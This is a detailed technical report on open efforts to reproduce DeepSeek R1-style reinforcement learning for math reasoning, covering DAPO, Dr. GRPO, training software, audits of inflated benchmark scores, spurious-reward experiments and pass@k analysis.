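The DAPO team's first attempt shows how far a competent group could get with the January paper alone. The team ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result with the same model. To find out why, they tracked the length of the answers, the variety in the model's choices, and the share of questions it always got right, as well as the reward. By 17 March they had raised the score to 50%, in about half as many updates as DeepSeek. Each of their updates used 512 answers, so this comparison is fairer than Open-Reasoner-Zero's, although it doesn't count answers that DAPO generated and then discarded.

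*DAPO* describes four techniques, one of which has two parts. The team added them one at a time and tested the model after each.

| Version | Failure it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | | 30% |
| + ignoring cut-off answers | Punishing sound reasoning for its length | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | Loss of variety | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | Abrupt punishment at the length limit | 41% |
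| + token-level loss | Too little weight on tokens in long answers | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | Questions that give no signal | 50% |

Training has to stop the model at some maximum length, and the usual practice is to count a cut-off answer as wrong. This makes the reward noisy, because a well-reasoned answer that runs too long gets the same punishment as one that was going in circles. DAPO first excluded cut-off answers from the update, then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the maximum of 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between, loses 0.5. Since a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a long correct answer still scores better than a short wrong one.

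The usual clipping limit contributed to a failure known as entropy collapse. The model's next-token probabilities quickly became so concentrated that its 16 answers to a question were sometimes almost identical, and it stopped trying new approaches. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the training objective provides no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one round. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain, while unlikely ones, such as a token that starts a different approach, gain slowly.

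The team raised the upper limit to 0.28, a technique it calls Clip-Higher. It kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening that one would let training push the probabilities of some tokens to zero. The effect of the higher limit compounds over many rounds. If every round raised a rare token's probability to the limit, the token would need about 13 rounds to become ten times as likely under the old setting and 10 under the new one. DeepSeek used $\varepsilon=10$ in R1's first RL stage, which fits the diagnosis, but disclosed this only in September. A group that read the January paper and chose the usual 0.2 would have unknowingly used a far tighter limit.

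Token-level loss changes how the algorithm averages. GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so every answer has the same total weight. Each token in a 10,000-token answer counts for only 1% as much as a token in a 100-token answer. As a result, training does little to reinforce useful steps in long correct answers or to discourage gibberish and repetition in long wrong ones. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group. The change added only one point to the score, but the team kept it because it made training more stable.

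Dynamic sampling, which brought the largest gain, deals with groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Such groups contribute nothing to the update, and they become more common as the model improves. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, the chance that all 16 answers to a question are right is $0.9^{16}$, or about 18.5%. That is about 95 questions in a batch of 512. At 95% accuracy the share rises to 44%, and at 99% to 85%.

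These figures assume that all the questions are equally hard for the model. Real problem sets mix easy and hard questions, which makes the waste greater at the same average accuracy. If the model always solved nine questions out of ten and never solved the tenth, its accuracy would also be 90%, but no group would give any signal.

As useful groups become scarcer, each update uses less information and becomes noisier. DAPO therefore keeps drawing questions until those with mixed results fill a batch. In the 90% example, it would need about 630 questions to find 512 useful ones. The team found that the extra work hardly affected total training time, because the slowest answers largely determine how long a round takes and the model reached the same score in fewer steps.

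The table is good evidence for the whole package but weaker evidence for each part. The team added the changes in a single order, so dynamic sampling might have contributed less if it had come first. AIME has only 30 problems, and even with 32 attempts at each, random variation in the model's answers alone gives a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, so steps of one or two points could be luck. The team also reports that the final reward in training often correlated little with accuracy on new problems, so a group that watched only the reward could easily have chosen the wrong settings.

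### Two biases in the formula

Four days after DAPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced some of the same trouble to two divisions in GRPO. Leaving aside clipping, GRPO gives each token of answer $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{|o_i|\cdot\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by $|o_i|$ creates a length bias. Suppose the model gives two wrong answers to a question, one with 500 tokens and one with 5,000. The penalty on each token is ten times weaker in the long answer, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Among correct answers the bias favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger reward.

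Dividing by the standard deviation creates a difficulty bias, giving very hard and very easy questions more influence relative to those in the middle. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the weights. If only one answer is right, or only one is wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies the weights by about 4.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It uses the reward minus the group's mean and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of the actual length. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's reasoning performance, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight of Nvidia's A100 GPUs and scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek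 assumed for its own chips, that would cost about $430. The score was 10 points higher than SimpleRL's from the same base model, a difference of only three problems.

Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed to R1-Zero's lengthening answers, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason more deeply. The bias can't be the whole explanation, because in their experiment answers grew longer with both algorithms while the reward was rising. But with GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the improvement slowed. The team also gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found expressions such as "Aha" and "wait" before any RL, so DeepSeek's training made this behavior more common but did not create it.

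The difficulty bias is less clearly harmful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, recommends Dr. GRPO partly because evenly split questions carry the most information. However, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's step on a question is proportional to the standard deviation, and the size of Dr. GRPO's step to its square. Both algorithms therefore concentrate on evenly split questions. A question with one correct answer in 16 has about 48% of the influence of an evenly split one under GRPO, and 23% under Dr. GRPO.

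In the same paper's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 99%. GRPO also moved relatively faster than Dr. GRPO on questions where nearly all the answers agreed. So the "bias" may be useful for making progress on hard problems. But the simulation represents each question by a separate probability, whereas in a language model, learning to solve one problem affects the others.

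By late 2026, these repairs had spread about as thoroughly as an algorithm can, and a practical guide could present them as standard options that each change one or two terms of a formula.

### The software and problem sets

The early projects were quick partly because the groups behind them didn't have to write much software. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with RL, dates from 2020, and the open-source programs OpenRLHF and verl appeared in 2024. Their developers had designed them mainly for training chatbots on human preferences, but the software already handled most of the difficult engineering, such as generating answers on many GPUs and updating the weights. To train on mathematics, a group had to replace the reward model with a function that checks answers. In Open-Reasoner-Zero this takes two lines of code that call Math-Verify.

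Projects of very different sizes used the same software. Pan and colleagues used verl, developed by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, for their $30 number-game experiment, and ByteDance used it for DAPO. Zeng and colleagues extended OpenRLHF for SimpleRL, and StepFun built on it for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

Shared software also spreads mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero and found the length bias in all five, although the PPO formula doesn't divide by response length. They suspect that programmers carried over a habit from pretraining, where every stretch of text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. Thousands of people could have run this code successfully without understanding what it was optimizing. But outsiders could find and fix the error only because the code was public.

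Public problem sets filled another gap in DeepSeek's release. Zhang and colleagues list 16 that developers had published for RL by the spring of 2025, including 17,000 mathematics problems from ByteDance, 103,000 from Tencent, 251,000 from the start-up SynthLabs, and 484,000 programming problems from Microsoft. Many of the sets draw on the same collections, so there was less independent material than these counts suggest. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for instance, took 72,000 of its problems from one of Hugging Face's datasets.

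Preparing these sets took more judgment than collecting them. Developers commonly removed proof problems, as DeepSeek had, and multiple-choice questions, where a guess can earn the reward. Several also removed problems that a model always or never solved. The DeepScaleR developers found that the never-solved problems often contained errors or had answers that a program couldn't verify.

ByteDance went further and used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was $11-2\sqrt6$, the model being trained now had to write it as $k-m\sqrt n$ and give $k+m+n$, which is 19. This removes a common source of wrong rewards, in which the verifier marks a correct answer wrong because it is in an unfamiliar form.

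Large companies thus supplied much of what the small groups used, including Alibaba's base models. ByteDance was an outsider only in that it didn't have DeepSeek's code and data. Its success with DAPO is evidence that know-how moved from one well-funded company to another. ByteDance then published its code, settings and problems, which made the same know-how available to people who could never have paid for the failed runs.

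### Where the recipes agreed and differed

The table compares these groups' choices, combining the survey's entries with details from the projects' own papers. The groups started from different models, so the scores are not a ranking.

| Project | Starting model | Training problems | Algorithm | Reward for | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | PPO | Correctness, format | – |
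| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | PPO | Correctness, format | 33.3% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 | GRPO | Correctness, format | 43.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | PPO | Correctness | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | Modified GRPO | Correctness, length | 50.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, three hardest levels | Modified GRPO | Correctness | 43.3% |

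All of them checked final answers with a program rather than a learned reward model. The survey also finds broad agreement that training works best on problems the model solves only some of the time. These points come from DeepSeek's approach or follow from how GRPO calculates advantages.

Despite the many new names, most of the algorithms gave similar results. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list six results for RL on Qwen2.5-32B, including DeepSeek's. Five of them, from variants of PPO and GRPO, lie between 47% and 50% on AIME 2024. The exception is ByteDance's VAPO, at 60.4%. It trains PPO's second network before the RL begins, uses DAPO's clipping and token-level loss, and partly trains the model to imitate its own correct answers directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do not differ much in theory.

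Groups disagreed about format rewards, which DeepSeek had used. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the sequel to SimpleRL, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that strict format rules hurt base models that were poor at following instructions. A model that solved a problem but failed to put the answer in a box lost its reward, which discouraged it from exploring. The researchers also trained ten base models with the same settings. Average scores rose for all ten, but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2% on AIME 2024, and Mistral-7B's longer answers turned out to be gibberish in several languages. Training also failed when the problems were too hard for the model, so a group with a different base model could not simply reuse a published problem set.

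Teams also disagreed about how to handle answers cut off by the length limit. Ignoring them gave DAPO its first six points, but the Chinese company Skywork tried the same thing on a distilled model and saw no benefit later in training, when answers could run to 32,000 tokens, possibly because a generous limit cuts off fewer good answers.

Some of the elaborate procedures may have been unnecessary. *JustRL* (2025), released in November, used one training stage and fixed settings on two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. It matched or beat more complicated recipes on mathematics with half the computing power. DeepScaleR had raised the length limit in stages, but that is evidently not the only way to get good results from a small model.

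Whether to use the drift penalty is the clearest example of a choice that depends on circumstances. Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Dr. GRPO all dropped it. Skywork found that it held the model too close to its starting point, so scores stopped improving. A few groups kept it and still did well. By spring 2025, a newcomer could reasonably have concluded that the penalty was left over from chatbot training and no longer needed.

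That advice failed in at least one larger run. The survey's replications used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with 1 trillion parameters, which reached 93.5% on AIME 2024. The researchers, from Renmin University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, had 320 Nvidia H200 GPUs. They chose their methods by comparing them on a model with 104 billion parameters. DAPO improved faster than GRPO there but was less stable, and when they removed the drift penalty from their first stage of training, the reward eventually crashed.

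The crash involved a rounding mismatch that isn't in any of the formulas. Large RL systems use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights. The two round numbers slightly differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. These differences grew during training until it collapsed, within about 800 steps in one comparison. Tang and colleagues kept the run stable by including the mismatch in the probability ratio, using higher precision for the most sensitive calculations, and restoring the penalty.

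Tang and colleagues also reversed one of DAPO's fixes. Token-level loss helped the base model learn to write long answers, but the answers then grew without limit, so the team went back to giving each answer equal weight. DAPO's researchers had adopted token-level loss to prevent unhealthy growth in length. Token-level loss strengthens both the reward for long answers that are right and the punishment for those that are wrong, so its effect on length probably depends on which kind is more common in a batch. Before switching back, the team retrained the base model on the shortest correct answers that RL had produced. This brought the two programs back into closer agreement, and the team could then safely drop the drift penalty.

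## Whether the reported gains survived re-testing

Most of the scores from early 2025 came from the groups that had trained the models, and each group tested in its own way. That April, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues at the universities of Tübingen and Cambridge put many of these models through the same tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They found that most RL-trained versions of DeepSeek's smallest distilled model were not significantly better than the original, although a few results held up well.

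### Why one run can mislead

AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to a model's score. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a number called the random seed determines the picks. With a different seed, the same model may solve different questions.

Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 30 questions, never solves 15, and has a 40% chance of solving each of the other 10. It averages 9 correct answers, or 30%. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{10\times0.4\times0.6}$, about 1.55 questions or 5.2 points, so nearly all runs will score between 20% and 40%. The difference between two runs of an unchanged model could easily look like a 10-point improvement.

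When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each, scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the ones in their main results are mostly between 3 and 7 points on this test and never above 9. The larger figures probably describe the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Over 20 runs, that gap is typically almost four standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 4 points can produce a 15-point gap.

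Averaging over $n$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$. Ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, would reduce a standard deviation of 5.2 points to 1.6. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that about 1 point of variation remains on AIME 2024 after averaging 32 answers per question, as the formula predicts. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a group needs about 16 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 98 runs for a 2-point difference. The original papers used from 1 to 64 attempts per question.

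Scores also depend on test conditions. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, changed some scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by as much as 8 points, even after averaging over several random seeds.

### Results under common conditions

For their main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same software and on the same type of rented GPU. They used ten seeds for both years of AIME and for AMC, a 40-question contest, and three seeds for three larger tests. They gave each model the sampling settings and prompt format that suited it, and their answer checker accepted equivalent forms of a correct answer. The table shows average scores before and after RL for some of the models.

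| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 34.7% | 22.3% → 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
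| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |

Nine of the models came from further RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1. Two of them were trained to shorten answers, so their lack of improvement is no surprise. STILL-3 and the three Open-RS models showed no significant gain overall. FastCuRL and II-Thought improved more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR had robust gains.

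The verdict on STILL-3 may be a little harsh, because one chart compares each model's ten-run average with the spread of single runs of the starting model. That spread is much wider than the uncertainty in an average. STILL-3 gained 6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the gain would pass a simple significance test. However, the model gained less than 2 points on AIME 2025.

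RL on base models worked better, especially on the larger tests. SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 76.9% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 64.3% for the base model and 82.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter model was the only one to beat Alibaba's corresponding version consistently. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' table, it is ahead on five of the six tests and slightly behind on Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, although they write that it was ahead on every test.

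A model's gain over its starting model is a better sign of overfitting than a drop in its score from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, because DeepSeek's distilled model also scored lower on AIME 2025 without any further training. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost about 1 on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero kept nearly all of their gains on AIME 2025.

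In spring 2025, outsiders got more dependable results from SFT on the written reasoning of stronger models than from RL, which fits the borrowed-model view. Hugging Face's Open-R1 model, for example, was trained by SFT and scored 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 35.5% on AIME 2025.

### How far the published scores fell

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) reported another audit, which averaged scores over 32 answers per question. *JustRL* also re-tested DeepScaleR for comparison with the paper's own model. Together, these results show which published AIME 2024 scores other researchers could reproduce.

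| Model | Original score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% | – |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 43.3% | 28.0% | – | – |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | – | 66.5% | – |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | – | 77.3% | – |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | – | 51.6% | – |

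Oat-Zero, the model trained with Dr. GRPO, was originally scored on a single attempt at each question. The re-test removed about two-thirds of its apparent gain over the base model. DeepScaleR consistently gained 8 to 10 points over its starting model in the re-tests, compared with the 14 points its developers reported.

On re-testing, the scores from ByteDance (DAPO) and Nvidia (AceReason) changed by less than 2 points. Both companies had averaged their scores over at least 32 answers per question. Polaris's developers had done the same, but its score fell by 6 points, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee a reproducible result. Tu and colleagues caution that some of the differences reflect different scoring methods and sampling settings.

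### Understated baselines and familiar questions

A gain can also look too large because the reported starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers with Alibaba's own figures and those from *A Sober Look*. They found that most of the papers had significantly understated the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly.

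One of the papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on the 500 MATH problems before training, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The paper's 28.8-point gain from ordinary RL shrinks to about 14 points against the higher baseline. But Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-testing the trained models. Better test conditions might have raised the scores after training too, so their analysis leaves the gains unproven but doesn't show that they are false.

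Answer formatting can greatly inflate a reported gain. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 62.9% with a lenient answer checker and 10.7% with one that required a particular format. Training that taught the model only this format could therefore raise its score on the strict checker by about 50 percentage points.

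Choosing which version of a model to report creates another bias. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one of the seven papers, by default reports the version with the best average on its six tests, chosen from versions saved every 20 steps. A 1,000-step run offers 50 versions to choose from, and the best of 50 noisy scores is likely to overstate how well that version performs.

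Some models had probably seen the test questions before any RL. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of the 500 MATH problems, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen's rate was 20% on AIME 2024 and zero on AIME 2025. This is strong evidence that the older problems were in Qwen's training data.

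Contamination might explain why LIMR and Oat-Zero, both based on this Qwen model, improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Their developers could also have chosen settings that happened to suit the older test. Or the newer questions might have been too hard for a model that solved fewer than 3 of the 30 at the start.

RL still produces gains on questions a model can't have memorized. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and found that RL with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that, after training on problems with added distractions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026, a contest held well over a year after the model's release.

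### Reporting since the audits

Several papers from 2026 are much more careful, although we can't tell from these examples how common good practice has become. One improvement is to repeat the training as well as the test. The 2025 audits tested finished models many times, but a second training run may produce a model with different results, even if the testing is perfect.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO in three pairs of training runs at each of two model sizes. The new method scored 1.9 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO in all six pairs, averaged over six mathematics tests. A gain that small would mean little in a single run tested on AIME, but it is believable here because it recurred in every pair.

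*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) examines whether RL is worth the trouble by comparing SFT on the model's own correct answers with GRPO. Both methods used the same questions, with three training seeds each. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on the main test.

In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) set their criteria for success before each training run and repeated one run with only the seed changed. A large gain in calling software tools appeared both times, but the mathematics scores differed by more than 2 points, and they reported that result as unreliable. The same untrained model's score also differed by 2.1 points between machines, so they compared models only on a single machine.

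Other recent results are still hard to interpret. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports a 3.3-point difference on AIME 2024 between the two best models in one comparison, but each model's score has a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between rounds of testing. The paper discloses this variation, so readers can discount the difference.

Even repeated runs can make a result look more reliable than it is. Li found that a fault in passing the random seed to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had made supposedly independent training runs identical. A researcher who missed the fault would have reported no variation between runs. After the repair, one method's scores had a standard deviation of 2 points.

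### Whether the runs were simply too short

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that a reliable and scalable RL recipe was still lacking. One reply is that the recipe was sound but academic groups stopped training too early. *JustRL* offers the best evidence for this. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for 4,380 steps using ordinary GRPO, with DAPO's higher clipping limit as the only special technique. DeepScaleR trained for 1,750 steps with half as many questions per step, so JustRL trained on about five times as many answers.

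The score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.9% to 52.6%, and on AIME 2025 from 22.4% to 38.8%. These gains are much too large to be seed variation, and most of the improvement carried over to the newer contest. The score also kept rising during the run, which suggests that the length of the run mattered. Tu and colleagues independently tested Nvidia's ProRL, another long run from the same starting model, and measured 45.6% on AIME 2024 and 33.9% on AIME 2025, close to Nvidia's own figures.

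The reply therefore seems right about why many small runs gained so little. But long training is expensive. JustRL's run of about 15 days on 32 GPUs would cost roughly $23,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Longer training also doesn't help every setup. When the JustRL researchers added DAPO's length penalty, the AIME 2024 score stalled at about 50% instead of 55%, and adding a more forgiving answer checker as well lowered it to 45%. The differences appeared only after about 2,000 steps, so a group with a smaller budget could have adopted both changes without noticing the harm.

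Short training can't explain the inflated claims, though, because the same Open-RS3 weights scored 46.7% in the developers' own test and about 30% in two others.

### Knowing whether a run has worked

Copied training code displays the reward, but a rising reward doesn't guarantee a better model, as DeepSeek found. In *What Broke & Why*, Luv Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also found that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when he used 500. A developer who doesn't check for such problems may keep a harmful change or publish a method that does nothing.

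The failed re-tests are evidence that the algorithm and software spread faster than this kind of judgment. They support the view that practical experience was held back, at least from small groups in early 2025, but they don't show that the leading developers were withholding a better algorithm. Some of the gains that failed re-testing may also have been reported because of haste or the appeal of a striking result, and auditors can't distinguish these causes from a lack of skill.

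Testing is probably easier to learn than training. The main auditors were academics working with public weights. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each test on a single rented GPU and published their code. A newcomer can reuse that code to check whether a model has improved, but if it hasn't, they still have to work out whether to change the data, the settings or the length of the run.

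## Whether the recipe or the borrowed model did the work

A gain that survives re-testing may still come more from the model a group downloaded than from the training it added. Most of the groups that rebuilt R1's methods in early 2025 started with Alibaba's Qwen models. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 13 of the 15 RL replications did so, in some cases with a version that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Another began with the group's own fine-tuned model. Only the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi clearly used a base model it had trained itself, MiMo. The starting models listed for the survey's SFT projects are all Qwen models.

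Qwen was a sensible choice because its weights were free and it was good at mathematics. But when nearly every experiment uses the same family of models, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from RL or from something peculiar to that family.

### Training with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by making the reward worse and worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems and changed only what earned the reward. The table shows how much the score on 500 MATH problems rose under each reward.

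| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random seemed to produce almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards carry no information about mathematics. The results were very different on Llama models and on OLMo 2, a model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle). Random and wrong rewards nearly always left these models about the same or made them worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards.

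Part of the Qwen effect comes from a low starting score, a problem Chandak and colleagues criticized in this paper and others. Hochlehnert and colleagues reported a higher score for the untrained model, and random rewards improved on that score by only about 6 points. The effect also nearly vanished on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. The imperfect rewards changed that score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

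Partly wrong rewards also harm Qwen models less than some others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on some questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. A group training Qwen could therefore fail to notice that its verifier was badly broken.

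Published methods had the same problem. Shao and colleagues re-ran two techniques that need few or no correct answers, including the one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families.

### Why random rewards might help

With coin-toss rewards, every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the adjustments should cancel out on average. Researchers have proposed several reasons why they might not.

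In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tended to do, because GRPO's clipping, as the DAPO team had found, favors tokens that are already likely. Qwen2.5-Math tended to write Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. It answered correctly 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

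Writing code more often can explain only part of the gain. If answers with code had stayed as accurate as they were at the start, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%. That is 11.5 points above the starting score of 49.4% that Shao and colleagues reported, or about half the gain from random rewards.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. They calculated an upper bound on the bias from clipping and concluded that this bias gives the model no useful signal. Clipping makes a model more certain of its choices, but in their experiments certainty alone did not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, where others had found little. They suggest that a strong model makes fewer mistakes, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them by accident.

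Another possibility is that spurious rewards help Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall memorized answers. Wu and colleagues think so, having shown that the model could complete many MATH problems from their opening words. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model scored far better without Alibaba's chat template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieval.

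Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems for *Probe with Participation Trophies*, so memory can't explain the gains they report. They applied RL to versions of OLMo 2 that Ai2 had saved during base training. For the version saved at the end of the long first stage, which used mostly web pages, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to an average of 82%, while random rewards added only about 4 points. Ai2 then began mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen text, some of it aimed at particular tasks. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 27 points.

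The effect was erratic, however. Four of the eight runs from that version ended at 59% or higher and produced most of the average gain. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 27, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw no effect from random rewards on the finished OLMo 2. A developer couldn't rely on random rewards, because identifying the runs that improved requires a test with correct answers.

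Mao and colleagues also gave two versions of the model the same practice answers with the same random rewards. The version from mid-training gained more on average, so the difference had to come from what each version had already learned. The prompt also mattered. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%.

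Gupta and Joshi treat the cause as an open question, and the conflicting results on Llama justify that. Comparing random rewards with correct ones is a more useful test of whether the borrowed model explains the gains. Before mid-training, OLMo 2 gained almost 80 points from correct rewards and hardly anything from random ones, so the gain depended on the verifier's information. The experiments discredit claims that rest on Qwen alone, especially those for weak or unusual rewards, but not RL with a sound verifier, which has also worked on other model families.

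### What pass@k measures

Even when correct rewards are clearly responsible for a gain, RL may have taught the model something new or made it succeed more often at problems it could already solve. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

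$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is the model's average score, and pass@$k$ with a large $k$ shows which problems the model can solve at all. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries and a 99.4% chance in 256.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises its chance on the first to 50% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 25%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

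Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many of the 2025 replications. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with the RL-trained versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. With one attempt per problem ($k=1$), the trained models were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

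Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, though they could no longer reach some others. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could give a student model new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

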